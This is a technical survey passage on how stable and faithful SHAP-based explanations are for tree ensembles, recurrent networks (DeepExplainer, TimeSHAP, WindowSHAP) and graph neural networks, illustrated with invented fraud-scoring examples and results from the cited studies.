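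Cost-sensitive training could plausibly cause instability too, because a few large loans account for much of the total cost and the model then depends heavily on which of them are in the sample. Whether the financial gain justifies this risk depends on how the gain is measured. For XGBoost, cost-sensitive training raised a score based on expected cost from 0.29 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, but raised savings from the actual lending decisions only from 0.475 to 0.491. The differences in savings between the eight types of model were not statistically significant. The AUC fell from 0.837 to 0.803.

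Sepúlveda, Baesens and Verdonck used perturbed synthetic and real credit data in *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* and reached the compatible conclusion that good predictions alone do not make a model reliable.

### Random forests

Random forests should give steadier SHAP rankings than boosted models, because they train their trees separately on random samples of rows and columns. One tree may split on last month's bill and another on the bill from the month before, and the forest averages over both. This is similar to averaging over 30 models trained with different seeds, but it happens within a single model.

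Most of the evidence suggests that explanations of random forests are more stable than those of boosted models. On the breast-cancer data, Caraker and colleagues measured a retraining stability of 0.922 for random forests, almost the same as DASH and far above the 0.376 of the best boosted model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) uses its own stability index to compare forests with three boosting packages. With LIME explanations on German Credit, the forest scored 0.79 and the boosted models 0.64 to 0.71. On a telecoms dataset, the forest's lead was only about 0.02, smaller than the spread of the scores.

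In Caraker and colleagues' simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the forest's rankings had almost the same Spearman stability as those of DASH (0.978 against 0.977), but its average top-five agreement was only 0.375, against 0.863 for DASH. Its prediction error was also 62% higher. On California Housing, it was the most stable method and the least accurate.

On the breast-cancer data, the forest scored 0.005 on a feature-removal test, against 0.143 for DASH. Caraker and colleagues conclude that the forest's SHAP values are stable but do not reflect what the model is sensitive to. The low score could also come from the near-duplicate columns. If a forest spreads its splits over radius, perimeter and area, removing one of them changes little, because the other two still carry the information.

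## Recurrent models: explaining a prediction that depends on history

A tree ensemble scores each row by itself, but a recurrent network scores a card payment using a hidden state that carries information from the card's earlier payments. Identical payments on two cards can therefore get different scores, and an explanation limited to the current payment leaves out part of what produced the score. Extending the explanation to earlier payments is difficult because of how the network stores information and because a sequence has far more inputs than a row.

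### How an LSTM keeps information

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a widely used recurrent design. At every step it updates a list of numbers called the cell state, $c_t$, and controls the update with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current row and the previous hidden state, then multiplies by another number:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

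The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state survives. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of a new value $g_t$ the network adds, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result enters the hidden state $h_t$. Farrahi explains in the lecture slides *LSTMs and GRUs* that long-term memory requires the cell state to stay the same from one step to the next, so the gates use sigmoid functions, which level off at 0 and 1. After thirty steps, a forget gate of 0.98 keeps a little over half of a stored value, while a gate of 0.5 keeps less than a billionth. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) works in a similar way with fewer gates.

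Some explainers start from the score and work backwards to the inputs, dividing each number's contribution among the numbers that produced it. Weighted sums are easy to divide, but when a gate multiplies a stored value, the explainer has to split the change in their product between them, as with the interaction term in a credit model. Suppose the gate is 0.9 and the stored value is 2 for the case being explained, against 0.2 and 1 for the background row. The product rises by 1.6, from 0.2 to 1.8. The gate contributes 0.7 if it changes first and 1.4 if it changes second. The Shapley split averages the two orders, giving 1.05 to the gate and 0.55 to the stored value.

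Gates also level off, so methods that use only the model's slope at the case being explained give misleading results. A sigmoid's slope is about 0.02 where its output is 0.98, compared with 0.25 at its steepest. The inputs that hold the gate open therefore appear to have almost no effect, although replacing them could close it and erase the memory. Each row also affects the score through many paths, because it influences the gates at its own step and, through the hidden state, at every later step.

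### DeepLIFT's rules and DeepExplainer

DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's explainer for neural networks, builds on DeepLIFT, a method that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje published in 2017. DeepLIFT uses differences from a reference input in place of slopes:

1. Run the network on the case and on the reference, and record the difference at every node.
2. Work backwards from the output. At a weighted sum, the multiplier for each input is its weight. At a curve with one input, such as a sigmoid, it is the change in the output divided by the change in the input.
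3. Multiply the multipliers along each route from an input to the output, and add up the routes.
4. Multiply the total by the difference between the input's value and its reference value.

In the example, the gate rises from 0.2 to 0.9 as the sum feeding it rises from −1.39 to 2.20. The multiplier is 0.7/3.58, or 0.195, about twice the gate's slope at the case being explained.

According to SHAP's README, DeepExplainer changes DeepLIFT by averaging over many background rows instead of using a single reference, and by applying the Shapley formula to products. That formula gives the 1.05 and 0.55 above. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 background rows for a good estimate of the baseline and 1,000 for a very good one.

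Even with the right rule at every node, the chained result need not be the Shapley value of the whole network. Suppose a simplified gate's output equals its input from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 above that. One feature adds 3 to the input and another adds 1, and the reference is 0 for both. Either feature alone would fully open the gate, so the Shapley formula gives each 0.5. DeepLIFT's multiplier is 1/4, so it gives the first feature 0.75 and the second 0.25. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, so checking the sum cannot reveal the difference.

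### What the library supports

SHAP's DeepExplainer can explain LSTMs, but TensorFlow users have had trouble with it. The documentation example *Keras LSTM for IMDB Sentiment Classification* applies it to a network that classifies film reviews, using 100 training reviews as background and 200 network runs per explanation. In a forum post titled *AttributeError*, a user reports that DeepExplainer 0.44.1 crashed on an LSTM under TensorFlow 2.10 because the explainer had no list of the network's intermediate values.

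A SHAP maintainer explained this kind of failure in a draft fix on GitHub, *WIP: Fix tf lstm*. TensorFlow 2 runs operations immediately by default, and DeepExplainer did not record them. The draft handled LSTM, GRU and simple recurrent layers when each layer fed only the next, but whether the contributions summed correctly depended heavily on the input. A user who tried it got gradients of zero. The maintainer found that all the SHAP values were zero too, because TensorFlow hid the individual operations inside a single call, and later wrote that there was no timetable for finishing the work. The GitHub *Issues* list also includes an April 2024 report of DeepExplainer values that did not add up to a TensorFlow model's output.

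SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) record PyTorch layer types that contributors added, such as SELU in May 2024 and Identity in June 2025. They contain no entry for LSTM support in DeepExplainer from version 0.44 (December 2023) to version 0.52 (May 2026), or in the 0.53 release candidate. Release notes can omit changes, so a team should test its own model with the library versions it uses. DeepExplainer's `check_additivity` option, on by default, compares the sum of the contributions with the model's output. Switching it off to get past an error removes the main warning that the explainer has mishandled a layer.

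Uddin and Aziz compared DeepExplainer's and Kernel SHAP's feature rankings for their fraud-detection LSTM on 200 validation transactions, and the Spearman correlation was only 0.49. The LSTM received single transactions, so history cannot explain the disagreement. The comparison shows that the two explainers are not interchangeable, but not which ranking was closer to the exact values.

### Expected Gradients and the summation check

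Expected Gradients avoids special rules for each layer. It needs only the model's gradient, which deep-learning software computes for an LSTM during training anyway. For a random background row $b$ and a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it measures the slope at a point on the straight line from $b$ to the case $x$:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{b,\alpha}\left[(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\right]$$

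The line runs from the background to the case, so it crosses the steep part of a gate even when the gate is saturated at both endpoints.

The software estimates this average from a limited number of draws, so the choice of background rows and the choice of points on the lines both introduce error. The gate example shows the error from the choice of points. A single draw at $\alpha=0.1$ gives the gate 0.77 and the stored value 0.27, which sum to 1.04. A single draw at $\alpha=0.9$ gives 1.33 and 0.83, which sum to 2.16. The exact values are 1.05 and 0.55, which sum to 1.6.

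With enough draws, the contributions must satisfy

$$\sum_i \phi_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_b[f(b)]$$

The difference between the two sides is the summation gap, also known as the completeness gap. A large gap proves that the estimate is poor, but a small gap is weaker evidence that it is good, because errors in different features can cancel. The check also cannot detect unrepresentative background rows if the analyst computes the baseline and the explanation from the same few rows. Expected Gradients does not always converge to the Shapley value. For the simplified gate that either feature can open, it gives 0.75 and 0.25, the same as DeepLIFT, however many points it samples.

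Uddin's revised fraud study, *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, reports the gap, which makes its explanations easier to judge. It explains an LSTM that reads the current transaction and the card's previous eight. The background was 1,000 random training transactions, but each explanation used 256 draws and therefore at most 256 of those transactions. The median gap was 0.038 on the logit scale, below the limit of 0.05 that Uddin had set before seeing the result. Two runs with different seeds and backgrounds had an average Spearman correlation of 0.990 over the top 20 features, so sampling noise was small in this experiment.

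### Choosing what to explain

Uddin's explanations cover only the current transaction's 445 columns and hold the card's history fixed. This is one of several choices, which can produce quite different explanations of the same score.

A hypothetical recurrent fraud model reads a password change, a login and a large payment, in that order. Its score starts at −4. A large payment adds 1, plus another 4 if a password change came before it, so this sequence scores 1. The background event is an ordinary login, and a sequence of three such logins scores −4.

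| Unit of explanation | SHAP values | What the values leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Columns of the current event, history fixed | Amount 5 | The password change |
| Current event, plus all history as one feature | Payment 3, history 2 | Which past event mattered |
| Events | Payment 3, password change 2, login 0 | Which columns mattered |
| Columns across all events | Amount 3, event type 2 | When each column mattered |
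| Cells (one column at one event) | Payment amount 3, type of first event 2 | – |

Every row adds up to 5, and each is correct for its own question. The first row is the easiest to misread. An analyst who sees only "amount 5" would conclude that the model is very sensitive to large payments, but the same payment after an ordinary history would get 1. Holding the history fixed makes it part of the baseline, which hides its effect.

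It can also create inconsistent records. Uddin's current row includes 14 columns that summarise the card's past, such as the time since its previous transaction. When the explainer fills these from a background row, they can contradict the history given to the LSTM. These columns also let the explanation attribute some of the prediction to the history indirectly, which partly makes up for leaving the history out.

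How much an analyst loses depends on the model. Giving Uddin's LSTM eight earlier transactions raised its average precision, a measure of how well a model finds rare frauds, by only 0.017, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In other models, the history accounts for most of the score.

### TimeSHAP

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), developed at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, extends Kernel SHAP to whole sequences. It removes an event by replacing all its columns with their training averages, and removes a column by replacing its value at every event with its training average. It then fits the usual weighted regression to a sample of coalitions.

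Long histories make this hard. Half the sequences in their test had 139 or more events, which gives at least $2^{139}$ coalitions, and the software sampled 32,000. Bento and colleagues therefore group old events together before the main calculation:

1. Split the sequence just before the latest event, and treat the older and newer parts as two features.
2. Compute their exact SHAP values, which takes four coalitions.
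3. If the older part's value is at least a set tolerance in size, move the split one event further back and repeat.
4. Otherwise, treat the older part as a single feature and explain the newer events one by one.

They tested the procedure on 1,000 sequences that a GRU model had flagged as account takeovers, running TimeSHAP ten times on each:

| | No grouping | Tolerance 0.025 | Tolerance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
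| Median number of items to explain | 138.5 | 14 | 9 |
| Sequences short enough for an exact calculation | 10% | 58% | 79% |
| Relative standard deviation over ten runs | 1.71 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

The last row is the standard deviation of the SHAP values divided by their mean. Grouping made this ratio much smaller, but at the chosen tolerance of 0.025 the spread was still about as large as the values. Events with values near zero probably inflate the ratio, so it may overstate the noise in the leading events, but a bank would need to measure that noise separately before relying on those events. The grouping rule can also hide old events whose effects cancel. If one raises the score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the older part sums to zero and TimeSHAP shows neither.

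In this model's explanations, earlier events accounted for 59% of the score on average, and the transaction under review for 41%. In one sequence of 286 events that scored 0.84, the current transaction contributed only 0.001. The largest contribution, 0.48, came from a change to the account settings four events earlier. A login and a transaction followed that change, a pattern that fraud analysts recognise as typical of stolen accounts. An explanation of the current transaction alone would not have shown the reason for the alert.

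TimeSHAP also gave the client's age high importance, and a later audit found that the model wrongly flagged older clients more often. This is evidence that the explanations can point to real problems. But Bento and colleagues judged the explanations mainly by whether they agreed with experts and ran no removal test, so the explanations have not been tested for faithfulness.

To explain individual cells, TimeSHAP uses another round of grouping. It finds the most important events and columns, then gives separate values only to the cells where they meet. Bento and colleagues illustrate this with a table of 60 events and 10 columns, or 600 cells. If two events and three columns are important, TimeSHAP explains six cells separately and puts the rest into seven groups. In one real sequence with more than 2,000 cells, the amount of the current transaction alone contributed 0.21 of a score of 0.57.

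When a model updates its prediction at every step, each prediction needs its own explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to intensive-care patients by explaining the prediction at each step from the data up to that step.

### Windows of time

TimeSHAP's grouping assumes that the oldest events matter least. Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues point out in *WindowSHAP* that this may not hold for every time series, and give the example of an artificial sequence in which the anomaly can occur before the end. They treat a stretch of consecutive readings of one variable as a single feature, because neighbouring readings are usually similar and explaining each one separately spreads the credit over many tiny values.

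Stationary WindowSHAP divides each variable's time series into windows of equal length. Sliding WindowSHAP moves one window along the sequence, compares it with everything outside it, and averages the results where windows overlap. Dynamic WindowSHAP starts with the whole sequence as a single window and keeps halving any window whose SHAP value exceeds a threshold, up to a maximum number of windows.

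Nayebi and colleagues tested the three versions on GRU-type models, using 50 cases from each of two brain-injury datasets and one set of intensive-care records. For 62 variables over 120 hours, Kernel SHAP needed about 90 GB of memory and 104 seconds. Grouping the hours into ten-hour windows cut the number of features from 7,440 to 744 and the computing time by 80%.

The WindowSHAP paper compares the quality of the explanations by altering the readings that each method ranked highest and measuring how much the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) increased. On high-resolution brain-injury data, the loss increased more than twice as much for WindowSHAP as for Kernel SHAP and TimeSHAP. On the hospital records of brain-injury patients, WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP did not differ significantly. On the intensive-care data, Kernel SHAP was slightly better in one of the two tests. The evidence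 for a gain in speed is therefore stronger than the evidence for a gain in quality.

The tests are also imperfect. One replaces a reading with the sequence's maximum minus that reading, which turns a heart rate of 80 into 40 if the highest was 120. Because the tests use prediction error, removing the readings behind a wrong prediction can lower the error, so a correct explanation of that prediction would score badly.

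A window's total SHAP value can be near zero because real effects inside it cancel, such as a sudden rise in blood pressure followed by an equally important fall. Dynamic WindowSHAP never splits such a window, so the analyst sees neither effect. Nayebi and colleagues treat a near-zero total as a sign that the window is unimportant, which is reasonable if the opposite values inside it are noise. The published rule also compares the threshold with the signed SHAP value rather than its absolute value, so as written it would never split a window that strongly lowers the predicted risk.

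More elaborate ways of choosing the windows seem to help little. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on five datasets. The number of windows affected explanation quality more than the method that placed them, and equal-length windows did better than most of the specialised algorithms. Dividing a window's SHAP value by its length, as WindowSHAP already did, improved the scores in most cases. None of the four classifiers was recurrent, so the results are only a reasonable starting point for an LSTM.

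One exception was an image-style network that classified the brightness of stars. A background of average values usually scored worse than a background of zeros when the test replaced readings with random noise, and the choice of background also mattered under other replacements. As with tables, how well a background scores depends on the test used to judge the explanation.

Grouping features before the calculation also gives different results from adding up their SHAP values afterwards. In the earlier model, the score rises by 8 only when three features are all present. Calculated separately, each feature gets 2.67, so the first two add up to 5.33. If the analyst groups those two first, the group and the third feature get 4 each. Both answers are valid, but a report has to specify which one it uses. *ShaTS* (2025) groups first, for anomaly detection in industrial equipment. It computes 44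 values, one for each sensor or actuator, whatever the length of the sequence, and its computing time stayed nearly constant as the sequences grew. With longer sequences, adding up separate values afterwards soon took more than a second per case, the limit for real-time use.

### The order of events

All of these methods replace events or readings in place without reordering them, so they don't explain the effect of order. Compare the invented fraud model with another that adds the extra 4 whenever a sequence contains both a password change and a large payment, in either order. For the original sequence, both models give the same output for every coalition, so their SHAP values are identical for every unit in the table. But if the customer makes the payment first and changes the password afterwards, the first model scores −3 and the second scores 1. An analyst could not tell from the SHAP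 values whether the model distinguishes a thief's typical sequence from that of a customer who changed the password after a large purchase.

TimeSHAP replaces an event with an average one rather than deleting it, so the network still reads the same number of events. Ten payments within an hour are a common sign of fraud, but the effect of that number stays in the baseline, and none of the SHAP values can account for it.

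An analyst who needs to know whether the order of events affects a prediction has to test it directly, by rearranging the events, rerunning the model and comparing the scores. Columns such as the time since the previous payment need recalculating for each new order, or the rearranged history will contradict itself. The change in score measures how much the model depends on the sequence, but it does not show how much each event contributes to that effect.

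## Graph models: features, neighbours or hidden dimensions

A recurrent network uses earlier payments on the same card as context, while a graph network can use any payment linked to the one it scores, for example through a shared device. Payments can also be linked indirectly, through a third payment. An explanation can therefore attribute a score to links between payments as well as to feature values.

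### Message passing

A graph consists of nodes (here, payments) and edges (the links between them). Duval and Malliaros (2021), in *GraphSVX*, break each layer of a graph network into three steps:

1. Compute a message from each neighbour's current numbers.
2. Combine the messages that arrive at a node, for example by averaging them.
3. Update the node's numbers from its old numbers and the combined message.

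GraphSAGE, a common design, applies one set of weights to the node's own numbers and another to its neighbours' average:

$$h_v^{(l)} = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(W_1 h_v^{(l-1)} + W_2\,\underset{u \in N(v)}{\text{mean}}\; h_u^{(l-1)} + c\Bigr)$$

Here $h_v$ is the list of numbers for node $v$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

In an invented example, a two-layer network scores payment T. Payment P used the same card as T, and payment Q used the same device as T. Payment R shares a device with P but nothing with T. Messages run only from earlier payments to later ones, and T is the latest. Each payment has two columns, which record whether it is large and how many failed PIN attempts came before it. Layer 1 keeps the first column and adds the neighbours' average number of failed attempts to the second.

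| Payment | Large | Failed attempts | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| P | 0 | 0 | (0, 4) |
| Q | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| R | 0 | 4 | (0, 4) |

Layer 2 produces T's final pair of hidden numbers. The first, $z_1$, again records whether the payment is large. The other also uses the average of P's and Q's results, which is 2:

$$z_2 = \text{ReLU}(4 \times 1 + 0 + 2 - 4) = 2$$

The score is the logit $-4 + z_1 + 2z_2 = 1$, a 73% probability of fraud. If T were small, $z_2$ would be zero and the score would be −4. So the failed attempts before R reach T through P, but they affect the score only because T is large.

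### One score, five explanations

SHAP can divide this score among several kinds of unit. The table uses an ordinary small payment with no failed attempts as the background.

| Unit | SHAP values | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| T's columns, with neighbours fixed | Large 5, failed attempts 0 | 5 |
| T's columns as one unit, all neighbours as another | T 3, neighbours 2 | 5 |
| Edges | R–P 2.67, P–T 2.67, Q–T −1.33 | 4 |
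| P and R as one subgraph, Q separate | P and R 4, Q 0 | 4 |
| Hidden numbers | $z_1$ 1, $z_2$ 4 | 5 |

The edge values come from removing links. With no links, T scores −3. The failed attempts reach T only if R–P and P–T are both present. The score then rises by 8 without Q–T and by 4 with it, because including Q halves the average. Q–T therefore gets a negative value although nothing about Q is unusual.

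The sums differ because the two explanations start from different baselines. Edge values add up to the score with all edges minus the score with none, as *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026) explains for a model that classifies sprays of particles. T is still a large payment when it has no edges, so that difference is 4. The values for T's columns are measured from a small payment and add up to 5. Ranking the 5 for payment size against the 2.67 for the edge P–T would therefore compare parts of different totals.

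The same choice arises in drug research. *Cross-Species Multitask Learning with Molecular and ADME Descriptors* explains one model in two ways. It applies Kernel SHAP to a molecule's measured properties, with the graph input held fixed, and an edge method to its chemical bonds. Neither result shows whether the properties or the bonds mattered more. The size of the unit being explained also matters. *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values* found that atom-level values could vary widely within a single chemical group, which made them hard to use in deciding how to modify the molecule.

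### Why hidden dimensions look stable

The April 2026 version of *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* explained its graph network by applying Kernel SHAP to the 64 hidden values the network computed for each transaction, while the explainers for the tree and recurrent models used 431 input columns. Kendall's W was 1.000 over 30 samples of test cases.

Most of this stability comes from the set-up. The network was frozen, so a transaction's 64 numbers never changed, and SHAP only had to explain the small network that turns them into a score. The test varied only the sample of cases. Ranking 64 items instead of 431 also leaves less room for disagreement. Some hidden numbers may have been zero for every transaction, as often happens with ReLU. Their SHAP values would then be tied, which could inflate W, as can happen with columns that no tree uses. This is a guess, but W is high enough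 to need an explanation. If it covers all 64 dimensions, a value that rounds to 1.0000 allows only about one swap of adjacent dimensions between any two of the 30 rankings.

An auditor could do little with such a ranking. In the example, $z_2$ contributes 4, but it mixes T's size, the failed attempts before R and the dilution by Q. The numbering of the dimensions is also arbitrary. Swapping $z_1$ and $z_2$ together with their weights leaves every score unchanged but reverses the ranking. A network trained with another seed may therefore store similar information in different positions, so comparing its dimension 17 with the old one is meaningless. A bank most needs to test whether the reasons stay the same after retraining, and it cannot do this with hidden dimensions without first matching them between the two networks. When the revised study ranked input columns instead, the graph network's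 rankings were the least stable of its four models under retraining.

### What fixed neighbours leave out

Uddin's revised study applies Expected Gradients to 445 columns of the current transaction while holding the messages from its neighbours fixed. This is valid because every link in the revised graph runs forward in time, so changing a transaction's columns cannot alter the messages it receives. The shortcut reproduced the full graph calculation to within about five millionths. In a two-layer network with links in both directions, changing a transaction would alter its neighbour's representation in layer 1, and so the message the transaction receives back in layer 2.

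But the explanation of the invented payment would then give 5 to its size and 0 to failed attempts. If R had been an ordinary payment, size would have received only 1. The other 4 come from T's size combined with the failed attempts before R, but the explanation attributes them to size alone. An analyst might clear the alert because the customer often makes large payments.

Uddin acknowledges that the analysis does not explain what the graph contributes. A control suggests that the graph added little to accuracy. The same network had an average precision of 0.393 when trained without edges and 0.376 with them, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. This is reassuring about the model as a whole, but single alerts could still depend heavily on messages from neighbouring nodes, because a network can rely on these without becoming more accurate.

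### Retraining and the choice of architecture

Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, tested how well a graph network's important columns survive a change of seed. For each class of node, their method works as follows:

1. Pick ten nodes of that class whose hidden numbers differ as much as possible.
2. Compute Integrated Gradients for each, which works like Expected Gradients with a single all-zero background row.
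3. Average the absolute values and list the top 20 features.

The formula varies only the node's own features, so it too holds the neighbours fixed.

The study trained four architectures on 13 datasets with five seeds each, 260 runs in all. The architectures differ in how they combine messages from neighbours. GCN weights neighbours by their number of links, GAT weights them by learned attention, GraphSAGE averages them and GIN adds them up. The table gives the top-20 overlap between seeds for four of the datasets.

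| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (research papers) | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| CiteSeer (research papers) | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Photo (Amazon products) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Squirrel (Wikipedia pages) | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

An overlap of 0.11 means two lists of 20 share about four features. Sahoo and Mishra quote that figure for CiteSeer as an example of instability, but the lowest score was 0.04. Of the 52 combinations, 47 scored below 0.5. The seeds changed the data split as well as the starting weights, so the test is harsher than retraining on identical data, though it may be closer to how a bank rebuilds its model.

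The explanation with the perfect score on Squirrel is poor. With only the 20 chosen features, the GIN model's accuracy was 0.200, which is chance for five classes. Masking those 20 raised its accuracy by 0.003, so the model was apparently not using them. If their attributions were all zero, ties would explain why every seed produced the same list. Photo's 0.95 is also doubtful, because accuracy with only its 20 features was 0.134, close to the 0.125 expected from guessing among eight classes. Masking them did lower accuracy by 0.10, however. Cora's 0.90 is more convincing, because accuracy was 0.79 with only the chosen features.

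Sahoo and Mishra's method is repeatable partly because it always picks the same ten nodes. Its lists therefore have an overlap of 1.00, while lists based on ten randomly chosen nodes overlapped by only 0.19 from draw to draw for one trained GCN on Cora. But the method's lists retained slightly less accuracy than the random ones on all three datasets tested. As with a K-Means background, fixing the choice hides the variation without making the explanation more accurate.

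The method does find features that a model relies on heavily. Sahoo and Mishra added an artificial column that matched one class 95% of the time and trained new models. The column ranked first for that class in 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, and in the top three in the others. This fits the pattern in tree models, where one dominant feature keeps its rank while the many weaker ones swap ranks.

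### GraphSVX: features and neighbours together

GraphSVX (Duval and Malliaros) uses a weighted regression like Kernel SHAP's to assign credit to the target node's own features and to every other node. It replaces an absent feature with its average value and removes an absent node's links. Removing those links can also cut off more distant nodes from the target. When a coalition includes a distant node but not the nodes connecting it to the target, GraphSVX restores a shortest path between them and gives the nodes along it average features.

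To save time, GraphSVX considers only nodes within reach of the network's layers and drops features whose values are close to average. It also samples features and neighbours separately, testing features with no neighbours present and neighbours with all features present. Duval and Malliaros observed identical explanations with fewer samples, but the explanations cannot be identical when features and neighbours interact. In the invented network, T's size adds 1 when T has no neighbours, and the neighbours add 4 when T is large. GraphSVX would assign 1 to size and 4 to the neighbours, whereas the joint Shapley values are 3 and 2.

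GraphSVX identified the known structure better than three rival methods on all but one task, in tests on artificial graphs with planted patterns and a set of molecules. Duval and Malliaros also added 20% random features to two sets of research papers, retrained the networks and explained 50 nodes. Almost none of the random features appeared among the top ones. This is a useful minimum check, but an explanation can pass it and still rank the real features badly.

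### GNNShap and EdgeSHAPer: credit to edges

*GNNShap* (Akkas, 2024) divides the prediction among edges. It first removes edges whose messages cannot reach the target, an average of 78 per node on Cora. It then samples coalitions of every size, runs them in batches and fits the regression. If a coalition leaves the target with no incoming edge, it reuses the score for an isolated node, which avoids about 20% of the model runs.

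Akkas compared the method with GraphSVX and others by removing edges and measuring the absolute change in the prediction. A version of GNNShap that samples mainly very small and very large coalitions, as GraphSVX does, separates the effect of the sampling from that of the faster software. These are the results for 100 nodes on Cora:

| | GNNShap, 10,000 samples | Same software, GraphSVX-style sampling | GraphSVX |
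|---|---|---|---|
| Change after removing the top 10 edges (higher is better) | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.178 |
| Change after removing the bottom 30% (lower is better) | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.074 |
| Time | 6.7 s | 24.1 s | 908 s |

The new sampling barely improves the identification of important edges. It mainly helps recognise unimportant ones, which matters less for a report that lists ten reasons. The comparison also put GraphSVX at a disadvantage because it scores nodes, and Akkas converted those to edge scores by averaging the scores of each edge's two endpoints.

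Akkas notes that the sampled values come with no accuracy guarantee, which is a serious limitation for some large graphs. One node in a co-authorship dataset had 10,530 edges within reach, so 10,000 samples are too few to determine a unique solution to the regression. Payment graphs contain similar hubs, such as a popular merchant's terminal.

*Protocol to explain graph neural network predictions* (Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath, 2022) describes EdgeSHAPer for molecules. The method estimates each edge's Shapley value separately by Monte Carlo sampling, adding the edge to randomly sampled sets of other edges and averaging the change in the score. Each sample takes two model runs, so 100 samples per edge would take about 172,000 runs for a node with 858 edges, the average in one of Akkas's datasets. This is practical for molecules, which have a few dozen bonds. GNNExplainer, an older method,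 looks for the smallest subgraph behind a prediction. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning*, EdgeSHAPer's main advantage over GNNExplainer is that its values have a sign, so a chemist can see which bonds lowered the score.

### SubgraphX: credit to a connected group

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which treats a connected group of nodes as a single player. The method starts from the whole graph and removes nodes one by one, using a tree search to choose which removals to try. It scores each group by its Shapley value, counting each surrounding node as a separate player, and returns the highest-scoring group below a size limit. For payments this could be the most readable unit, since "these three payments, linked through one device" is close to how an investigator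 would describe a fraud ring.

To save time, SubgraphX includes only nodes within the network's reach and samples 100 coalitions per group. On 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms, the exact calculation took over ten hours, while SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule. Removing the part of the molecule that SubgraphX identified changed the prediction by 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer, which took 16 seconds. Larger graphs take much longer. Akkas gave up on SubgraphX after it took more than 6,000 seconds for 15 nodes with fewer than 50 edges each.

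*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* compared such methods on artificial graphs with known explanations and on real molecules. SubgraphX was the most accurate on average on the artificial graphs, but another method was more stable and none did well on every measure. Explanations were more faithful on the artificial graphs than on the real molecules, so tests on planted patterns may not show how well a method will work on payment data.

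Other work builds the graph into the game. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks with Myerson Values for Cheminformatics Approaches* uses the Myerson value, a relative of the Shapley value in which the links determine which nodes can cooperate. The node values still add up to the prediction. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) computes joint effects exactly, which would let an explanation credit R and P as a pair instead of splitting their effect between them.

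### Deleting a node or blanking it

SubgraphX sets absent nodes' features to zero and leaves their links in place, because Yuan and colleagues consider graphs very sensitive to changes in structure. *Predicting Toxicity toward Nitrifiers by Attention-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks and Transfer Learning* does the same with atoms and bonds, for the same reason. In the invented network, the choice decides which payment gets the credit:

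| Treatment of an absent payment | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it and its links | 2.67 | −1.33 | 2.67 |
| Delete it, but restore paths to distant payments (GraphSVX) | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| Set its columns to zero and keep its links (SubgraphX) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Every row adds up to 4. Deletion credits P for connecting R to T, while zeroing credits only R, the payment with the failed attempts. An investigator might want either answer. Zeroing is not neutral either, because zero is an ordinary value for failed attempts but may be extreme in a column such as time since the last payment.

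Removal tests have the same difficulty. Deleting R–P or P–T lowers T's score from 1 to −3, and deleting Q–T raises it to 5. Akkas's measure takes absolute changes, so on the logit scale all three edges look equally important, although Q only dilutes an average. Deleting many edges can also leave a node with far fewer neighbours than any in the training data, the graph version of the implausible-input problem. Testing an edge explainer by deleting edges also favours it, just as testing a SHAP explanation with its own background does.

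Diaconu and Pele (2026), in *Explainable AI in Financial Fraud Detection*, compare two boosted-tree models with a GraphSAGE network on the card-fraud dataset that Uddin used. They combine SHAP values for columns with tests that remove edges and nodes. They found that the trees had the higher AUC but the graph model was better for interpreting patterns across transactions, and they recommend using both.

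It makes sense to show links beside columns, since the columns alone would hide R's role in the invented alert. But the effect of removing a link does not belong in the same ranking as SHAP values, because it measures one change with everything else present, while a SHAP value averages over many coalitions. Making T small lowers its score by 5, and deleting R–P lowers it by 4. These effects add up to 9, although T scores only 5 above an ordinary payment with no links, because both changes remove the effect of the failed attempts.

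The graph model's benefit is also unproven on these data, because Uddin's network did no better with edges than without. Removing a link can show that the model reacts to it, but not whether the link indicates fraud. A cleaner test replaces the neighbour with an ordinary payment and keeps the number of links the same. Replacing R this way lowers T's score by 4, while replacing Q doesn't change it.

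## The same data explained through different models

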